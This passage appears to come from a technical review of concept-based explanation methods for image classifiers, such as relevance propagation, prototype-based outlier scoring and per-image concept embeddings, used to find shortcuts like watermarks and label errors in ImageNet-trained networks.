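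The fullest results are in a workshop paper by Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, which used one in every hundred ImageNet training images. The rule flagged 23% of them. The published examples include:

- a drawing with the label "weasel", which the model classified as a comic book
- a blurred safety pin, which it classified as a can opener
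- a picture containing both a shovel and a lawn mower, with only "shovel" as its label
- a close-up of two ants on wood, which it took for a cliff

These are real problems with the data, but only the shovel picture has a labelling problem, and its label is incomplete rather than wrong. The model's answer differed from the label in all four cases, so a list of misclassified training images would have included them too. The rule would be more valuable if it found images that the model classifies correctly for the wrong reason, such as the watermarked horses.

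A rule that flags a fixed share of images will flag that share of any collection, even a flawless one, so the 23% does not estimate how many images are faulty. For example, if the rule flags 5% of images on each of five unrelated directions, about 23% will have at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁵). A common alternative flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the nearer quartile. This catches about 0.7% of normally distributed values and more if there are many extreme ones, so the number of flags at least depends on the data.

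Because the share of flagged images is fixed, the evidence has to come from comparing them with the rest. The model's accuracy was 0.90 on the flagged training images and 0.93 on the others. When the researchers chose images using random directions or single channels, accuracy on those images was 0.92, so the discovered directions added little. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because Graziani and colleagues also count 184 errors among the flagged images, which they give as 1.8% of the sample. If 23% of the sample was flagged, the error rate among flagged images was about 8%, and their accuracy was 0.92, the same as with random directions.

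They repeated the test on 1,000 validation images and flagged 22% of them. Accuracy was 0.73 on the flagged images and 0.78 on the rest. The flagged images contained about 59 of the 231 errors, or 26%, compared with the 22% expected from a random selection of the same size. With so few images, this difference could easily be chance. The model's estimated uncertainty was also somewhat higher on the flagged images (2.13 against 1.96), which fits the idea that they are harder to classify. But hard images are only a small part of what an auditor wants to find.

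The interquartile range also limits which shortcuts the rule can detect. Suppose a direction's coefficient is 1 for images of watermarked horses and 0 for all others. If 20% of the images have the watermark, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0, and every watermarked image lies outside the range. If 30% have it, the 75th percentile rises to 1, and no image lies outside the range.

### Concepts with more than one direction

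All of these methods describe a concept by a single vector, which may not cover both tiger stripes and zebra stripes. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben et al., 2023) represents a concept as a subspace, such as a plane, which contains many directions. The method clusters the activations at individual positions into groups that each lie close to a subspace. The principal components of each group span its subspace. The method assigns whatever the concepts do not cover to a remainder.

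Suppose a layer has three channels and one concept occupies the plane of the first two. A position with activations (3, 4, 1) splits into a concept part (3, 4, 0) and a remainder (0, 0, 1). The length of the concept part, √(3² + 4²) = 5, measures how strongly the concept is present, and sorting by this length retrieves images. The concept's relevance, which is how much it contributes to the class score, also depends on the class weights. With weights (1, 0.5, 2), the concept contributes 3 + 2 = 5 and the remainder contributes 2, giving a class score of 7, apart from a constant. At a position with activations (0, 5, 1), the concept is just as strong but contributes only 2.5.

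The parts add up to the score, so an auditor can see how much of a decision the concepts don't explain. The sum is exact only if every step after the chosen layer is linear, as they are after the last hidden layer of many networks.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) found that people had trouble with these concepts and changed how the method identifies them. They divide each image with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, and keep segments that cover at least 1% of the image. They then pass each segment and a mask through the classifier. From the second convolutional layer on, the network ignores values that depend only on the hidden region, so they don't need to rescale the segment or surround it with grey. The clustering into subspaces and the scoring follow Vielhaben and colleagues.

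A study with 41 participants tested whether people understand the concepts. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five groups of examples. The images came from ten ImageNet classes. Participants were right 70% of the time with the new method, 43% with ACE and 31% with the original subspace method. They said they recognised 67% of the new method's concepts, 46% of ACE's and 50% of the original method's. The original method's concepts were often recognisable one by one but too similar to tell apart. ACE scored much higher in its own study, 99%, but on a different task. Here participants had to distinguish between concepts of the same class, as an auditor must.

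A second test examined whether the relevance scores reflect what the model relies on. Grobrügge and colleagues masked the concepts in 500 validation images, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. They also started from fully masked images and restored the concepts in the same order. Accuracy fell faster with the new method than with either of the others. When concepts were restored, the new method did at least about as well as the original subspace method, while ACE was close to random. The test included only concepts present in at least 75% of images, so it is weak evidence about a cue that appears in a fifth of them.

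The method found human hands among the main concepts for "tailed frog", a possible spurious feature. It could miss other faults because of how it selects segments. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a copyright line 150 pixels wide and 12 high covers slightly less than 1% of the area, so the method would discard it before clustering. A colour cast or blur over the whole picture has no outline to segment. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clarity of their concepts to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines people had drawn. So although the method needs no concept labels, it still looks for concepts in the kinds of regions that people tend to mark.

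## From 2019: finding unusual predictions by comparing which concepts the model used

Graziani and colleagues flagged images by how strongly a direction is present in the network's activations, but a strongly present direction may have little effect on the prediction. Another group of methods therefore compares what contributed to each prediction. A prediction is unusual if the contributions to it differ from those to most other predictions of the same class.

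### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method that Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to PASCAL VOC, is an early example. It starts with a heatmap of pixel contributions for each picture. The method shrinks all heatmaps to the same size, links similar ones to form a graph, and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. If the heatmaps fell into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the auditor looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, and then inspects examples from each cluster.

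For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse images formed four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other things that go with riding. In the other two, it lay on the watermark, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. These two presumably split because the watermark's position differs in the resized heatmaps. A cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a cluster at all.

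SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. They had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

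Early applications covered only hundreds of images at a time and still required a lot of manual work. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2019) automated more of the procedure to apply it to ImageNet.

### How relevance propagation works

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output score among the input pixels by passing it backwards, layer by layer. TCAV instead tests the effect of a small change in the activations.

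Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, usually the activation of i times the weight between them. If neuron j has relevance R_j, neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. Suppose a horse picture has a class score of 8, of which a "mane" channel accounts for 6 and a "lettering" channel for 2. Both channels take input from two neurons, one for the left half of the picture, with activation 2, and one for the right half, with activation 1. The weights from the left and right neurons are 1 and 2 for "mane", and 3 and −2 for "lettering".

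| | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "mane" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution to "lettering" | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Relevance from "mane" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Relevance from "lettering" | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Relevance in the heatmap | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The last row still adds up to 8 because the rule redistributes relevance without changing the total. The right half receives −1 from "lettering" because its contribution to that channel was negative.

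The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the sum is 0.1, so the two inputs receive 60 and −59 times the relevance of the neuron above. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, which limits such values but loses some relevance. Another variant, the z⁺-rule, counts only positive contributions.

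### Relevance for single channels

In the example, the heatmap shows that the left half mattered most, but not that half of the relevance there came from the lettering. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recovers this information by setting the relevance of all channels except one to zero before passing the remaining relevance further back. Keeping only "lettering" gives the heatmap (3, −1), which puts the watermark on the left, and keeping only "mane" gives (3, 3). A channel's concept relevance for the prediction is the sum of its relevance over all positions, here 6 for "mane" and 2 for "lettering".

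An auditor still has to find out what a channel stands for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead sort the images by the channel's relevance, which they call relevance maximization. This is also a form of concept retrieval, and the images it retrieves depend on which class's score the auditor is explaining.

The two rankings can suggest different meanings. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, several channels were relevant to a watermark across a picture of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that these channels detect white strokes, while those with the highest relevance suggested that the network uses them to detect written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and recorded the network's confidence in each of the top classes. The watermark had helped the network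 recognise the safe but was not necessary.

They also searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, often so faint that a person could easily miss them. But the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing it altogether could therefore damage valid predictions, so the researchers suggest correcting the affected classes separately.

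Channels with similar activations can also have opposite effects. Four channels responded to buttons or keys in pictures of remote controls and laptops. The two for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the reverse. If an auditor ranks images by activation, remote controls and laptops may appear close together even though the network uses these same channels to tell them apart.

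Achtibat and colleagues tested the explanations on people with no particular background in AI. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. With the new method, they recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it had one and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 75% and 53%. Integrated gradients reached only 54% and 50%, which is close to guessing, but the people who saw them were the most confident. All participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show how well they would have found an unknown one.

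### Prototypes, and how far a prediction lies from them

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses concept relevance to judge how unusual a prediction is. Its method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), describes each prediction by a vector ν with one entry per concept. Each entry is the concept's relevance divided by the sum of the absolute relevances of all concepts, so it can be read as a share. For simplicity, the paper treats each channel as one concept, although directions from a factorisation would also work. The vector covers everything in a layer that contributed to the prediction, unlike a local concept embedding.

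PCX collects the vectors of all training images in a class and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread along each concept and which concepts vary together. The mixture adds up several such clouds:

p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

N is the density of one Gaussian, and the weights λ_i add up to 1. Each Gaussian's centre is a prototype, a typical pattern of concept relevance for the class. Because a centre may not match any actual image, PCX shows the closest training image instead.

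For a new prediction, the outlier score is the log-likelihood under the mixture for the class, and lower values are more unusual:

L(ν) = log p(ν)

The difference from the nearest prototype then shows what is unusual about it:

Δ = ν − μ_i

Positive entries in Δ mark concepts that the model over-used, and negative entries mark those it under-used. In one of the paper's examples, the model relied more on water and less on red colour than is typical when classifying a flamingo. Suppose the class has two equally weighted prototypes, with relevances for red and water of (0.50, 0.05) for close-ups and (0.30, 0.20) for birds standing in water. The remaining relevance belongs to concepts that the example leaves out. Around each prototype, the two relevances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

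A new picture has the vector (0.20, 0.30). The second prototype is nearer, and Δ is (−0.10, 0.10), so red is under-used and water over-used. Each difference is two standard deviations, so the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. A Gaussian's log-density falls by half the squared distance, so the log-likelihood is 4 lower than at the prototype (−0.5 against 3.5). An auditor would compare this log-likelihood with those of other images in the class, because the absolute value means little.

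The covariance can change whether a picture counts as an outlier. Pictures of more distant birds presumably show less red and more water, so the two relevances may vary in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.8, the squared distance of the same picture falls from 8 to 4.4. A picture with both values two standard deviations above the mean would have a squared distance of 40, because that combination hardly ever occurs.

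### How well the scores separate images

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with plain activation as the basis for prototypes in three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. The table lists their results in that order, averaged over several layers, for relevance under the ε-rule and for each channel's maximum activation. Higher is better throughout.

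| Measure | Relevance | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection (AUROC, in percent) | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

Faithfulness measures how far the class score falls when the researchers switch off the concepts that matter most to the nearest prototype. Stability is the similarity between prototypes fitted to different subsets of the images. Sparseness is higher when a few concepts account for most of a prototype. The stability and sparseness results are probably connected. Vectors with positive and nearly equal entries all point in roughly the same direction, so activation prototypes would look stable even if they captured little.

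For coverage, Dreyer and colleagues pooled images from eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes to the pool, and checked whether new images were assigned to the right prototype. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For outlier detection, they added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well the log-likelihood separated them from images of the first eight. They say the whole comparison is based on 20 classes, but in the appendix they describe a broader selection for these two measures, with seven random draws from each of seven families, such as terriers, snakes and cats.

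The advantage of relevance over activation is large and appears in all three networks. But the "outliers" are ordinary pictures of related animals. A lynx among house cats belongs to a different class, and relevance already depends on which class score the method explains. An auditor mostly wants to find odd images within a class, such as a cat the network recognised by its blanket. The comparison doesn't measure this, and the paper gives only individual examples of such cases, including an ostrich behind a fence. The network classified the ostrich correctly, but the image's log-likelihood was low because the fence was highly relevant and the shape of the head contributed less than usual.

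The choice of relevance rule also affected outlier detection. A composite of the z⁺-rule and the ε-rule, an established choice for readable heatmaps, scored only 65.6, 73.3 and 68.2, so a rule that produces readable heatmaps is not necessarily the best one for finding outliers.

A second set of tests used images from unrelated collections, such as rooms and surface textures, as out-of-distribution inputs. Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with three existing detectors. The first, softmax confidence, is the probability that the network assigns to its top class. The second, the energy score, also uses the overall size of the class scores. For example, two classes with scores of 10 and 0 yield the same softmax confidence as 2 and −8, but the second case counts as less familiar under the energy score. The third, the Mahalanobis method, fits Gaussians to activations. The table shows the average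 AUROC in percent over three networks and four outside collections.

| Method | CUB-200 (birds) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy score | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis method | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, log-likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX was clearly best on the bird photographs, while the energy score did slightly better on the other two datasets. An auditor who only needs to catch unrelated images could therefore use the energy score, which is simpler to compute. The figures come from a reduced version of PCX with one prototype per class, so they don't show whether using several would help with this task.

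PCX adds a reason for each verdict, including the wrong ones. For example, PCX accepted a blurred photograph from a collection of scenes as a normal "Windsor tie". Comparing the photograph with the nearest prototype showed that a "blur" concept was highly relevant in both. The missed outlier led the researchers to a fault in the classifier, which had come to associate blur with the class. Many of the training pictures of ties had a low resolution.

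### Shortcuts that are typical of their class

Dreyer and colleagues found two shortcuts in the "carton" class of ImageNet, one through the prototype and the other through outliers. When they fitted a single prototype to a VGG-16, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture. A group of training images far from this prototype showed cats sitting in cartons. For these images, the network used the cats' features as evidence for "carton" and assigned the class a high probability.

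An outlier score would have led an auditor to the cats but not to the watermark, because images with the watermark are normal for the class. Even the cats are outliers only under some settings. With eight prototypes, one represents the cats, and images close to it no longer have an especially low log-likelihood.

How much images with a shortcut stand out depends on how common the shortcut is. Suppose we measure one concept, a watermark, whose relevance is about 0.4 in marked images and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If 5% of the images are marked, a single Gaussian fitted to the class has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the marked images lie 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. If 30% are marked, the mean rises to 0.12 and the standard deviation to 0.19, so the marked images are only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

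With a second Gaussian, the outlier score can miss even the rarer shortcut. If 5% of the images are marked, the typical marked image would then have a log-likelihood only 2.9 lower than the typical unmarked one, about the same as an unmarked image 2.4 standard deviations from the centre of its own Gaussian. Adding prototypes therefore makes a rare shortcut harder to detect with the outlier score, although the shortcut becomes easier to see in the list of prototypes.

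The same thing happens with recurring label errors. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains so many tigers that they form a prototype. In one of the paper's examples, a ResNet-18 correctly recognised an orange cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket, but PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier, and the nearest prototype was a tiger. Other prototypes showed buses and cars in "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages, and leopard lacewing butterflies in "lacewing", a class meant for a different kind of insect. Prototypes for white wolves behind fences and dogs with tennis balls pointed to further possible shortcuts. An auditor would find all of these by looking at a few prototypes per class, without the outlier score.

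Anders and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing natural shortcuts with backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel in a fixed position, to images of other classes and gives them all the target label. An older method for finding backdoors computes the direction v along which the activations a of a class vary most and scores each image by

τ = ((a − mean of a) · v)²

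A backdoor image labelled "horse" may actually show a ship, so it is likely to have a high score. A watermarked image of a horse is harder to detect because it also has all the usual features of a horse, and the watermark influences the network less than a trigger would. Anders and colleagues confirmed this difference by applying the score to versions of a handwritten-digit dataset with each kind of artefact.

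If nearly every image has the shortcut, outlier detection can flag the few images without it, because those are the unusual ones. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) studied such datasets, with few images and a very strong link between the shortcut and the label. Many methods for repairing a classifier require someone to mark which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested these methods once with the true markings and once with markings from SpRAy, since the only other broadly suitable option they knew of was manual annotation. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. This limits its use in fields such as medical imaging, where data are often scarce.

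### Few images, and misleading reasons for a score

PCX has a related problem with small groups because it estimates a covariance matrix for every prototype. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. The bird dataset has about 30 training images per class, which is too few to determine the matrix. The density formula requires the matrix's inverse, so the estimate needs some artificial correction before the formula will work. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points.

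The results suggest that PCX is still useful despite this. It did best on the bird dataset, where using Euclidean distance, which needs no covariances, lowered its score by only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, using covariances raised the score by 6.3 points. Euclidean distance may therefore be the safer choice for a small class. A rare sub-concept has even fewer images than its class, and each added prototype leaves fewer images for the others, so the covariance is least reliable in the groups where an auditor might look for an unusual shortcut.

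A prediction can be correctly flagged as unusual but given a misleading explanation. Suppose one concept differs from the prototype by 0.10 and normally varies by 0.10, while another differs by 0.03 and normally varies by 0.005. The first has the larger difference, but if the two vary independently, it adds only 1 to the squared distance, while the second adds 36. Dreyer and colleagues describe how to include the covariances in the explanation, which would rank the second concept first, but in their examples they use the plain differences to identify over-used and under-used concepts.

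Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that outlier detectors often give the right answer for the wrong reason. They tested three kinds of detector on handwritten digits and on photographs of industrial products with known defects, and compared the location of each defect with the pixels that had raised the outlier score. On pictures of wood, a density-based detector had an AUROC of 94.7%, but the similarity between its explanations and the true defects was only about 32%. It responded mainly to the wood grain, although the defects were small holes.

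Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to the detector's structure. In many dimensions, the distances between points become more alike, and the density estimate reduces to the distance from the average image. Even a harmless difference from the average then raises the score. These detectors worked on pixels, whereas PCX works on concept relevance, which suppresses much of what the classifier doesn't use. But PCX's mixture of Gaussians is also a density model. With hundreds of channels, many small, harmless deviations could add up to a low log-likelihood, so it is worth checking what produced the score before treating an image as faulty.

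### From classifiers to object detectors

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said et al., 2026) extends PCX to networks that outline floods or locate cars in drone images. For each outlined area or detected car, the researchers compute the relevance of every channel, and they fit the mixture as before. The flood network contains gates, where one branch scales the signal from another, and the researchers assign all relevance to the signal being scaled.

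They tested the relevance scores by deleting and inserting channels in order of importance and measuring how the prediction changed. Relevance under the ε-rule ordered the channels much better than activation did, and activation was only slightly better than random. Two gradient-based methods also did well, so the advantage does not depend on LRP.

The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred cars. Heydari and colleagues took the relevances from a layer in the network's first block, which may be why three of the groups differ mainly in colour. The blurred group covered 11% of the training samples, and its relevance vector pointed almost exactly opposite to the average for cars, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. The researchers see this as a data quality problem and propose warning the user whenever a new detection falls into the group. Such a warning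 can catch faults that are too common for the outlier score to flag, if someone has first inspected the prototypes.

Heydari and colleagues also show a case in which the outlier score worked. The detector had mistaken a roof window for a white car, and PCX flagged the detection because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles was far more relevant than in the nearest prototype. They call their work a pilot study and do not report how many of the detector's mistakes, or how many of its correct detections, PCX flagged. The detector made plenty of errors they could have used to measure this, since its F1 score for cars was only 0.57. The F1 score combines missed and false detections and is at most 1.

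## 2023 to 2025: one concept vector per image, for retrieval and outlier detection

PCX compares predictions by everything that contributed to a class score, but an auditor may want something narrower, such as how a network represents the cat in each picture. Net2Vec fits one vector to all the cat pictures together, so it can't show how they differ. The concept regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar can cover several clusters, but they describe whole pictures and don't locate the concept within them.

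In *GCPV*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate concept vector to each image, then looked for groups among the vectors. The first version covered two object detectors, YOLOv5 and SSD. By March 2025, Mikriukov and colleagues had renamed the vectors local concept embeddings and extended the method to vision transformers.

Refitting a global vector to random subsets of the pictures would not be a practical substitute for computing one vector per image. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 100 car pictures belong to one sub-concept, a random draw of 10 pictures has about an 8 in ten million chance of including at least 7 of them. Hardly any subset would therefore yield a vector that represents the sub-concept.

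### Fitting a vector to one picture

The auditor first needs a mask c, which is 1 wherever the picture shows the concept and 0 elsewhere. If there are several cats, one mask covers them all. The network then processes the picture, and the method combines the activation maps A₁ to A_C of one layer into a predicted mask:

m = σ(v₁A₁ + … + v_C A_C)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Mikriukov and colleagues resize the maps and the mask to 100 by 100 positions, start with all weights at 0, and adjust them over 50 rounds to bring m closer to c. The final weights are the image's local concept embedding.

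To measure how close the two masks are, they adopt the loss function of Net2Vec, which is based on the agreement at each position:

agreement = mc + (1 − m)(1 − c)

This agreement equals m on the concept and 1 − m elsewhere, so a perfect mask scores 1 everywhere. The published loss equation lacks the minus sign needed to make the loss low when the fit is good, so minimising it as printed would produce an inverted mask that covers the background. The first version used the absolute error |m − c|, which equals 1 minus the agreement whenever c is 0 or 1, so minimising it maximises the agreement. The published masks cover the objects, so the later fits must also have maximised the agreement.

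The starting weights matter because the sigmoid is nearly flat when its output m is close to 1. Its slope is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only 0.01 at m = 0.99. If all weights start at 1, hundreds of positive activations can add up to a score high enough to push m close to 1 everywhere. The slope is then almost zero, even at positions where m should be 0, so the optimiser has little gradient to correct the weights. This may explain why 96.6% of the fits in one layer of the detector DETR failed when the weights started at 1, compared with 1.2% when they started at 0.

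### Why the background affects the vector

The formula for m has no constant term, so a position where every channel is 0 has a score of 0 and an m of 0.5, which is the threshold. In a layer without negative activations, the background can fall below 0.5 only if some channels that are active there have negative weights.

Suppose a layer has three channels, for fur, screens and grass. In one picture, a cat with activations (4, 0, 0) sits beside a monitor with activations (1, 3, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) give an m of 0.98 for the cat and 0.73 for the monitor, so the mask would include both. The weights (1, −1, 0) keep the cat at 0.98 but lower the monitor to 0.12. If the same cat sits on a lawn with activations (1, 0, 3), the weights that separate them in the same way are (1, 0, −1). The two weight vectors are 1.4 apart, even though the cat's activations are the same in both pictures.

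Vectors can also differ in length for reasons that have little to do with the picture. At a threshold of 0.5, the weights (3, −3, 0) produce exactly the same mask as (1, −1, 0), but the two vectors are 2.8 apart, twice the distance between the monitor and lawn vectors. The first version limited this by penalising large weights. In that version, Mikriukov and colleagues chose not to rescale the vectors to equal length because they thought it could distort the comparison. Some of the distance between two pictures' vectors may therefore only reflect how large the weights had become when optimisation stopped.

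### Turning tokens into maps

A convolutional layer already produces maps, but Mikriukov and colleagues first have to put a transformer's patch tokens back into rows and columns. ViT, the standard vision transformer, takes the patches row by row from a 14 by 14 grid. Counting from 0, token 30 therefore belongs in row 2, column 2, because 30 = 2 × 14 + 2. The first number of every token forms the first map, the second number forms the second map, and so on up to 768. The fitting is then the same as for a convolutional layer.

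They have to leave out the whole-image token and the second half of DETR, which produces one output for each of a fixed set of "object queries" (learned slots for possible objects) rather than one per patch.

SWIN, another transformer, is harder to analyse. Its tokens exchange information only within small windows, which the model shifts and merges from layer to layer. In the early layers, parts of one object can lie in different windows. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that the same entry in two tokens may then represent different things, in which case no single set of weights would fit both.

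### How well the vectors fit

The researchers tested six networks. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional classifiers, and ViT and SWIN are transformer classifiers, all trained on ImageNet. YOLOv5 and DETR are object detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects. The main tests used 3,212 masks from 2,382 COCO images, covering 19 concepts: people, eight kinds of vehicle and ten kinds of animal. A second set had 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC 2012. A third had 165 pictures of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training and the researchers outlined by hand.

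Excluding SWIN, the average overlap (intersection over union) between the fitted and true masks was 0.52 to 0.75 on COCO, 0.61 to 0.81 on PASCAL VOC and 0.75 to 0.91 on the capybaras, depending on the network and layer. The capybaras were the easiest to outline even though they were unfamiliar to the networks, presumably because most of their pictures are simple close-ups. A good fit therefore shows only that the layer distinguishes this object from this background, not that the network has learned the concept.

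Some fits failed completely, with an overlap of 0. In a test with 950 COCO masks, MobileNetV3's failure rate was at most 1.2% in any layer, while ViT's rose from 1.2% in the earliest layer tested to 10.2% in the last. SWIN's failure rate was 96.7% in its first tested layer, 24.9% and 47.6% in the next two, and 6.7% in the last. With a finer grid of 200 by 200 positions, which took four times as much computation, the failure rate fell to 4.2% in ViT's last layer but was still 71.7% in SWIN's first.

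Mikriukov and colleagues attribute many failures to small objects, whose masks can disappear when resized, and to labelling errors or pictures where the concept looks very unusual. Other fits fail because no weighted sum separates the object from the background, or because the optimiser gets stuck. Pictures with failed fits cannot be compared with the rest, so they drop out of any search for outliers. It makes sense to inspect them separately, because some of them are the mislabelled and atypical pictures an auditor is looking for.

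The next table compares the per-image concept vectors with global ones on COCO, using the last layer tested in each network. The cluster averages come from the grouping described below, and the researchers used the best-matching average for each image.

| Network | Picture's own vector | Cluster average | Average of all vectors | Net2Vec | Single channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
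| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Single channels, as in Network Dissection, did badly everywhere. The average of all vectors also did badly in most networks, which suggests that one average loses much of what the separate vectors contain. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the cluster averages as comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better, which is true for the three convolutional networks, but the cluster averages were clearly worse in the last layers of the three transformers. They were better in the middle layers of DETR (0.51 against 0.45) and ViT (0.45 against 0.42).

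The researchers fitted the picture's own vector to the same mask they tested it on, which gave it an unfair advantage in this comparison. Even so, it did no better than Net2Vec in ViT, and for animals in EfficientNet it did worse, at 0.58 against 0.64. A fit to a single picture could have arrived at the global weights, so the optimiser must have missed better solutions. If so, two pictures' vectors can also be far apart because one of the fits was poor.

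The researchers also added noise to 950 pictures, correlated the new vectors with the old ones, and concluded that the vectors are consistently robust. With Gaussian noise of 1% of the brightness range, the average correlation was at least 0.95 in five of the six networks, but only 0.79 in SWIN's last layer. With 10% noise, it ranged from 0.47 in that layer to 0.85 in ViT's middle layer. These figures are hard to interpret without the correlation between vectors of different pictures. If the vectors of two different cat pictures typically correlate at 0.5, a drop to 0.47 would mean that the noisy picture's vector retained nothing specific to the original picture.

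### Grouping the vectors

To find sub-concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues use hierarchical clustering with Ward's linkage. Every vector starts as its own cluster. At each step, the method merges the two clusters A and B for which the merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster averages. The amount added is

|A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × d²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of vectors in the clusters and d is the distance between their averages. With three points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, merging the first two adds 0.5. Merging this pair with the third point adds 13.5, and a jump of this size suggests stopping before the second merger.

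The result is a tree, which the researchers cut by hand when it contains only one concept. With this method they found near, mid-distance and distant cars in the two detectors, but only near and mid-distance cars in the four classifiers. The classifiers may not represent distant cars in enough detail, because ImageNet pictures mostly show a single object close up and the deep layers of classifiers have coarse maps. "Person" split by activity, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

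For a tree with many concepts, an algorithm decides where to cut. It starts at the root and accepts a branch as a cluster if more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept, or if it contains less than 5% of all vectors. Otherwise it applies the same test to the two smaller branches. The purity of the clustering is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. If the 19 COCO concepts were equally frequent, a single cluster containing every vector would have a purity of 0.05.

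On COCO, SWIN's last layer had the highest purity, 0.61, meaning that about four in ten of its vectors were in a cluster dominated by another concept. The best layers of the other networks reached 0.48 (DETR), 0.47 (EfficientNet), 0.45 (ViT), 0.43 (YOLOv5) and 0.30 (MobileNetV3). All six networks did better on PASCAL VOC, where their best layers ranged from 0.38 to 0.72.

The first version reported purities of 0.84 to 0.91 for YOLOv5 and SSD, but with a different selection of concepts that excluded objects covering less than 2.5% or more than 80% of the picture. When the researchers replaced the exact masks with filled bounding boxes or ellipses, purity in YOLOv5 fell from 0.90 to 0.85 under the looser of their two clustering settings. An auditor without exact masks could therefore start with boxes, which are much quicker to draw.

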